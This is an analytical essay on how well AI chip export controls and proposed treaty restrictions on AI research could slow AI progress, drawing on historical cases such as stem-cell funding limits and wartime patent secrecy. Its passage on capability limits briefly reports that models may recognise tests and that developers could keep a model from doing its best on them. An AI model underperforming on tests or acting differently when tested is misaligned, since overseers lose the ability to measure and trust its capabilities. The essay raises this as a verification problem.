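China's total shortage of computing power is smaller than the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies own many Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. Dan Wang writes in *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity.

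Export rules are one possible reason for a sevenfold gap, but a difference in spending could be enough to explain it. Chinese laboratories are short of both chips and money, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in a single year. That is about nine times as much per company per year.

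However, companies budget less for chips when they can't buy good ones. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem" and blaming the chip bans. McGuire makes a similar point about China as a whole. It has built a great deal of energy supply, and he has no doubt that it would also have built some of the world's largest AI data centres if it could have bought the chips. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules, but the executives who run Chinese laboratories say they are short of compute, and they know their own constraints.

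The rules have also changed too often for anyone to measure the effect of a steady policy. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, then allowed them again in July. In December it agreed to allow sales of the faster H200.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. If they did, they later fell behind again. In 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's host on the CFR podcast, spoke of an American lead of three to six months. That November, Wang put the lead at six to nine months, and later in the month *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could reach nine. The gap may be growing, but these are loose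 judgements by different people and weak evidence of a trend.

A lead of a few months is fairly consistent with a sevenfold advantage in computing power. In the last section's calculation, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year. If both countries used equally good algorithms, the one with a seventh of the compute would be ln 7 / ln 11.25 years behind, or about ten months. The measured gap is slightly shorter.

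The calculation is rough, because national capacity is a poor guide to how much compute goes into a single model. Still, it explains how export rules can restrict chips effectively but delay AI progress only a little. While effective compute grows this fast, even Huawei's 26-fold disadvantage against Nvidia would mean a delay of only about 16 months.

McGuire thinks faster adoption of AI could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. At the present pace, a country would need 38 to 126 times as much compute as its rival to have a lead that long. The same compute advantage gives a longer lead when progress is slower. If algorithms stopped improving everywhere and only chips and spending grew, a sevenfold advantage would give a lead of about 18 months instead of ten. A restriction on AI research would therefore make export rules more effective, as long as both countries observed it.

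### Less compute also slows research

Testing new methods takes chips, so a country short of them should also invent better algorithms more slowly. One informal estimate is that cutting compute to a fifth, with the same researchers, would roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress. It assumes that the pace is proportional to compute raised to a power of about 0.5, which implies a slowdown by a factor of 2.2. An exponent of 0.43, based on a survey of forecasts, implies a factor of 2.0.

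The effect would be larger if AI systems did all the research, because a laboratory with fewer chips could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. Researchers working side by side partly duplicate each other's work, so the estimate uses an exponent of 0.25 for the lost researchers, compared with 0.5 for the lost experiments. The exponents add up to 0.75, so the pace would fall by a factor of 3.3, rounded up to 3.5 in the estimate.

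The halving depends on how easily people can replace chips. The last section's formula for research effort gives these results when compute falls fivefold and the number of researchers stays the same:

| *σ* | Research effort left |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 54% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| Close to 0 | 20% |

The top and bottom rows correspond to Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, and their data are not enough to tell which is right. But even in the most favourable case, a fivefold cut removes almost half the effort, and that conclusion is much safer than any single number in the table.

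With an exponent of 0.5, a sevenfold shortage of chips would slow China's algorithmic research by a factor of 2.6. If Chinese laboratories had only their own discoveries, their algorithms would improve about 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and they would fall behind by another factor of two each year. The gap between models shows no effect that large. The most likely explanation is that Chinese laboratories also use discoveries made elsewhere (knowledge spillover). American companies now publish less of their best work, and if they keep more of it secret, the shortage of chips should begin to slow Chinese laboratories more.

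### Leakage through methods, models and chip design

Chinese developers can still get several inputs to AI under export rules, the most important being algorithms. For example, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's low-cost models to better use of memory and to synthetic data (training material written by AI systems). McGuire was not surprised by the models. He thinks a moderately advanced model was always going to be possible with few chips, and that DeepSeek's true costs were much higher than the company reported, perhaps $500 million.

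Another open input is the output of American models. Developers can train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, but American companies have begun to crack down on it. Ahmed lists that crackdown among the pressures on Chinese laboratories, along with the export controls and the immaturity of China's own chips and software.

General knowledge of chip design also leaks. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy EUV machines, and Epoch AI expects that until at least the end of the decade it won't be able to print transistors more densely than a 5-nanometre process allows. Huawei has therefore turned to methods that don't need denser transistors. In its first roadmap, it promised that the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, would be four times as fast as the Ascend 950. Denser transistors would supply only a factor of about 1.2, so the remaining factor of 3.3 would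 have to come from using larger pieces of silicon and joining more of them in one package.

Huawei has since raised the target to seven times, partly by designing circuits for lower-precision numbers (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). It also connects more chips to make up for each chip being weaker. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent, and Huawei plans systems of 8,192.

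Huawei is making the same kind of substitution with memory. Half of the chips it makes in 2026 will probably use slower, ordinary memory, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce in China. Huawei aims these chips at the first stage of answering a question, when the model reads the prompt. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data to and from memory.

Nvidia can use these methods too. It is also enlarging its packages and plans to stack layers of logic in 2028, two years before Huawei. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 7 times as fast as Huawei's in 2026 and 17.5 times as fast in 2027. Leaked know-how lets Huawei keep improving, but so far Huawei has not caught up.

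### Displacement to Chinese chips

Export rules also move production. The clearest sign is that developers now use Chinese chips for some work they would otherwise do on Nvidia's. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, they have started to run popular models on Chinese chips and are beginning to train on them too.

Much of this "domestic" production has so far relied on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output, chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory make up about a third of the units. They provide roughly two-fifths of the computing power because many are the faster 910C.

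Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smugglers also bring finished chips into China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, about five times the power capacity of Horinger's AI buildings.

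### Do the controls work, or do they create a rival industry?

Supporters of the controls point out that few companies make the necessary machines. McGuire names five, all in the United States or allied countries, that produce the vast majority of advanced chip-making equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States.

McGuire also argues that the rules become more burdensome over time. Each generation of models needs more chips, so staying six months behind costs more each year.

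CFR's article on the chip deficit uses similar reasoning to argue against loosening the rules. It calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The claim is plausible, since three million H200s can do as much arithmetic as all the chips Huawei would make in about three and a half years at its 2026 rate.

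Critics reply that the lead is too short to matter. Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but now has doubts, and suggests that how quickly businesses and armies put AI to use may matter more than a lead of three to six months at the frontier. Chatham House argues that developers who are short of chips find ways to need fewer, and that US policy has been too erratic for allies to plan around. Chatham House would keep export controls but add compute thresholds, checks on who rents computing power, and limits on what users can ask advanced models to do, so that someone who got round one measure would still face the others.

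Another objection is that the controls push China to build the chip industry they are meant to deny it. There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Hugging Face notes that China was building its own chip industry for years before the AI boom, so some of that expansion would have happened anyway. The controls probably sped it up by giving Chinese AI companies a reason to buy chips they would otherwise have rejected, though nobody has measured by how much.

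The timing of this effect matters as much as its size. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, and they do not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after that. A government that wants to slow China's AI in the next few years therefore gets the benefit of the controls first and faces most of the drawbacks in the 2030s. If it expects the most dangerous systems to arrive in the 2030s or later, the controls look much less attractive, because a China with its own chip industry would no longer need anything they can block.

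## How well can restrictions on AI research itself hold?

Research on algorithms has no bottleneck like the few companies that make AI chips. But governments have restricted single fields of research before, and economists have measured the results well in two cases: American limits on stem-cell funding and wartime secrecy orders on patents.

### Stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the more than 200 kinds of cell in the body. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998, and the work divided American politics because it destroyed the embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could support research only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to create and study new lines, but they had to keep that work in a separate laboratory.

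Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect with citations. They took 16 core papers on human embryonic stem cells from a government report of June 2001 and counted the later papers that cited them, separating American authors from foreign ones. American science might have been losing ground anyway, so they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field also took off in 1998 but faced no restriction. In simplified form, with changes measured in logarithms:

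effect of the policy = (US change − foreign change, for stem cells) − (US change − foreign change, for RNA interference)

By this measure, American follow-up research was 51 per cent below its expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002–03 and 29 per cent below in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically clear. Top universities and teams with foreign members accounted for most of the recovery. State money mostly came too late to explain the recovery, since no state handed out research grants before December 2005.

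The figure for 2001 may not reflect the policy, since Bush announced it in August and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. But American researchers may also have been losing ground for some other reason.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall decline. It identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. The American share was 34 per cent, the same as in RNA interference and higher than the 29 per cent in other stem-cell research. The disagreement is largely about timing. Only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years, so a slump in that period hardly affects the total. Comparing shares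 also can't show whether American scientists, who had pioneered the field, would have had a larger share without the restrictions.

Vakili and colleagues did find that the research moved. After 2007, publications rose steeply in the states that had started funding it early and fell in those that never did. Almost 30 per cent of American papers had a foreign co-author, usually from a country with permissive rules.

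Countries that restricted the research itself, such as Germany and Italy, lost much more ground than the United States. Together they produced only 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010, but 28 per cent of other stem-cell papers. Permissive countries produced 54 per cent of the human embryonic papers and 43 per cent of the others. Some of this difference may reflect public attitudes rather than law, but it suggests that a ban holds back research at home much more than a funding limit does, and that the research continues abroad.

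Neighbouring fields also supplied substitutes. Furman and colleagues decided against using research on adult and animal stem cells as their main comparison because laboratories that lost funding could easily switch to it. A better substitute came in 2006 and 2007, when Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned ordinary skin cells, first from mice and then from people, into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells. The group chose which genes to try using what biologists already knew about embryonic stem cells, and a restriction on new work could not remove that knowledge.

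### Wartime patent secrecy

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. The office issued about 11,200 such orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one application in 25, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. Inventors who disobeyed could be sentenced to two years in prison. In November 1945 the government lifted nearly all of the orders at once, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy.

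Gross (2022) used that mass release in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to study how secrecy affects later invention. Secret patents filed in 1940 typically stayed hidden for years, and those filed in 1945 for only months. Gross compared each with ordinary patents from the same technology class and year, which reduces the bias from officials choosing more important inventions for secrecy. Among secret patents from inventors without government research contracts, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-up work without ending it.

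The effect on firms lasted longer, until at least 1960. Firms that received secrecy orders on a larger share of their wartime applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. Small firms and those without government contracts drove this result. Gross can't tell to what extent firms stopped inventing or only stopped filing patents.

To test whether secret patents stayed secret, Gross traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. Until 1945, other patents and books used the words from secret patents no more than the other new words. After the secret patents were released, use of those words jumped. This is good evidence that little leaked out, but the patent orders weren't the only reason, because the military was also classifying its own work.

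The wartime scheme had an advantage that a restriction on AI research would lack, because inventors who wanted a patent had to bring their ideas to a single office. AI researchers can post a paper or code online without asking anyone. The patent office can still issue secrecy orders but rarely does. It issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications.

### Nuclear secrets and encryption

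Nobody has measured the effects of the nuclear and encryption rules as carefully. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information on nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. This principle is known as "born secret". In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together mostly from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the principle violates free speech.

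The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a nuclear bomb in 1949 despite the secrecy around the research. Controls on materials have probably done more than secrecy to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that knows how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are hard to hide.

The American government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules until 1996. The rules did not prevent the most important discovery, a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. Two years later other researchers published a practical version based on prime numbers. Opponents of the rules later printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. The rules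 held back the use of encryption more than its discovery, because they forced American companies to sell weaker versions abroad.

New AI algorithms, like encryption, are text and code that people can copy in seconds. But leading AI models also need a great deal of computing power, which makes them a little more like nuclear weapons. Restrictions on AI research would therefore probably work best alongside control of large data centres.

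### What the draft treaty covers

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines the two. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

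Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think that a limit on compute would fail without them. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, 16 chips could do five years into the treaty what 3,888 could do at its start. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

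The table lists the research that the treaty would restrict. The right-hand column gives the author's reading of what it leaves open nearby.

| Restricted research | Nearby work left open |
|---|---|
| Better methods for training general-purpose AI | Statistics, numerical mathematics |
| Training spread over many sites, or designed to evade the compute limits | General research on networks and databases |
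| Kinds of AI other than machine learning, if they could lead to superintelligence | Neuroscience, psychology |
| Manufacture of AI chips and their components | Basic materials science, optics, plasma physics |
| Design of faster or more efficient AI chips | Chips for phones, cars and games |

A new treaty body would sort restricted work into research that governments must monitor and research they must prohibit, and it could revise the categories as technology changed. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. In the United States, a ban on publishing code would probably conflict with the reasoning of the 1996 encryption ruling.

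How much research the rules cover depends on their wording. The rules in the 2025 paper cover only training methods that would bring AI significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed. *Article VIII*, an online version of the treaty's research rules, also covers improvements in the efficiency of AI "deployment, or use". Read literally, that could include a more efficient way of running today's chatbots.

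Leaving statistics research unrestricted would probably weaken the treaty only slightly, because the treaty would forbid most of the AI research that applies statisticians' findings. Faster chips can improve AI without that research and could alone sustain about 17 per cent of present progress, so Scher and colleagues would restrict chip research too.

The treaty's restrictions on chip research would also do the most damage to other fields. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". They point out that inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers. Those differences help inspectors count finished chips, but they don't help separate research on making AI chips from research on making phone chips, because factories use some of the same processes for both. Prohibiting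 work on smaller transistors would slow improvements in phones and medical scanners as well, while allowing it would let AI chips keep getting better.

The treaty permits AI for specific purposes, including drug discovery, climate modelling and materials science. These exemptions are hard to police. A program that searches for new materials might find a better chemical for printing circuits, and that work would be both permitted materials science and restricted chip research. A treaty body would also struggle to identify the basic science that will matter for future chips, as it would have struggled in the 1980s to identify research on X-ray mirrors.

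The number of people affected gives a rough idea of what a broader restriction would cost. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to building the leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
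| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

A restriction on the first two groups would leave conference researchers free to publish new methods. A restriction that covered hardware employees would close the largest remaining gap, but most of them don't do research, and many work on products unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring hardware companies instead of individuals, since a few people could not build a chip factory by themselves.

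### Checking what researchers do

Scher, the draft's first author, followed it in June 2026 with a list of 28 ways to check compliance. Eight are for finding secret projects, such as interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. Twelve are for known organisations such as today's AI companies, where inspectors could review code or work on site. Five would check what registered chips are being used for, and three are meant to stop dangerous methods and models from spreading.

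Interviews and whistleblower schemes could start quickly, but most ways of checking chips need years of development. One promising idea is for inspectors to check the code of every large training run for new methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but using it on a large monitored cluster would reveal it to the inspectors.

Scher thinks the people able to advance the leading models probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to monitor. But the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme that it hid for nearly two decades after signing the treaty banning such weapons. An AI project might need far fewer people and no dangerous materials.

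Illegal research would also need few chips. The treaty would leave clusters equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer unmonitored, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's study required no more than eight. Anyone with the money could therefore legally own enough computing power to do illegal research.

Most researchers would probably obey a ban. Scher guesses that it would cut the effort spent on advanced AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. If the pace of research rises with the square root of effort, as in the illustrative models of earlier sections, algorithms would still improve at 10 to 32 per cent of their old pace. A threefold yearly improvement would become about 1.1- to 1.4-fold. Progress would probably be slower still, because people working in secret can't learn from each other's publications.

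Restrictions on AI research could become harder to enforce as AI systems take over the research. For now, a secret project needs experts as well as chips, and any of those experts might reveal it. Once AI can do the work, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research much by themselves. That is less reassuring now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

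Scher's remedies include checking what people ask models to do and preventing the training of models that can do AI research. For example, a treaty might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. Such a rule would not remove existing models, and copies of their weights could fit on a few hard drives. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems doing the research.

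### Hardware overhang

A temporary halt could also be followed by a burst of progress. If chips keep improving while AI development stops, developers can train much larger models as soon as the halt ends. This is called a hardware overhang. Such a burst might be more dangerous than steady progress, because safety researchers would have little time to study each generation of models before the next arrived.

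The size of the overhang depends on what continues during the halt. If price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year for five years, the same money buys 3.7 times (1.3⁵) as much compute. The table compares this with two faster rates and converts each gain into months of progress at today's speed, with effective compute growing 11.25-fold a year.

| What keeps growing for five years | Yearly growth | Extra compute at the end | Months of present progress |
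|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, at the slower estimate | 1.3× | 3.7× | 6 to 7 |
| Price-performance, at the faster estimate | 1.5× | 7.6× | 10 |
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3× | 390× | 30 |

In the first two cases, a laboratory would get back less than a year of the five it had lost. The third case assumes that companies keep buying chips at today's pace to run existing models, and that developers can use the same share of the world's chips for training as before. Even then, developers would immediately recover only half of the lost time, and spending is unlikely to grow that fast for five more years. These figures leave out new algorithms, which would also accumulate if the halt were badly enforced.

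AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhangs, in which a technology improves steadily, pauses for an outside reason, and then rapidly returns to its old trend. The search found no clear example.

The closest case was the land speed record. It stood still from 1939 to 1947, as the war shifted industry to other work, and made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose quickly for two years. But it did not quite return to its old trend before stalling again. Optical cables did catch up after a pause, but technical difficulties caused the pause, not an outside restriction.

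AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. After scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the pause, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that has faced a ban, and the workers may take years to return. A ban can also reduce demand for the input whose improvement would create the overhang, which for AI is chips.

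The search is fairly weak evidence about AI. Temporary bans on important technologies are rare, so there were few cases in which an overhang could have appeared. Naval building between the world wars is a possible counterexample. A 1922 treaty stopped the major powers from building new battleships for over a decade, and the United States built warships very quickly in the 1940s. But the war would have caused a building boom even without the treaty.

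The draft treaty partly addresses the problem. It allows chip production to continue, but its governing council could cap the number of AI chips made each year to prevent stockpiling. Even if the cap only allowed companies to replace old chips, the new ones could still be faster unless the restrictions on chip research also held.

### Limits on what AI can do

Governments or companies could limit how capable AI becomes, rather than restricting its inputs. Such a limit would apply whether an advance came from an AI laboratory, a statistics department or a chip factory, so in principle advances in other fields could not get around it. But it would need a good way of measuring capability.

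In late November 2026, a few months after a July employee letter on pacing, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits of this kind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

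Perplexity takes little computation and gives a single number. It also reflects advances in chips, data and algorithms, as long as they improve text prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December by publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate on the idea. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

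OpenAI's record supports Kaplan's objection, since a perplexity limit would have captured very little of its models' progress between 2022 and 2025. A broader set of tests would capture more, but it would be harder to agree on, and developers could still keep a model from doing its best on the tests. Scher notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that nobody can yet determine the most a model can do.

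A limit on capability, unlike one on FLOP, would not need tightening as algorithms improved, but it would become harder to enforce. If chips improved 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold each year, the cost of reaching the limit would fall 4.5-fold a year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $54,000 five years later. By then, an agreement among a few laboratories would cover only a small fraction of those able to train a model beyond the limit.

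Timing is another weakness, because a developer can measure a model's ability only once training is under way, when the dangerous version may be nearly finished. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop training well before that point, because once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who can train another. The researchers therefore set their compute threshold below the amount used for many 2025 models, which would also stop many harmless models.

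### Objections to slowing down

Opponents of slowing AI object that any of these methods would delay the benefits better AI could bring, such as new medicines. To reduce this loss, the draft treaty permits existing models and specialised research, but some loss would remain because general-purpose models are often useful for specialised work too.

Enforcement could also give governments too much power. The draft would let them interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors inside companies, and Scher warns that bad actors could use these powers for political repression. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a weaker reason to accept the surveillance if superintelligence is far off or if nobody could control it.

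The most common objection is that rivals would not slow down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they expect another country would catch up within a couple of years. Their estimates fit the stem-cell case, in which research moved to places that allowed it. But the stem-cell researchers who moved needed little more than a laboratory and a grant, while an AI developer training a leading model abroad would also need tens of thousands of chips.
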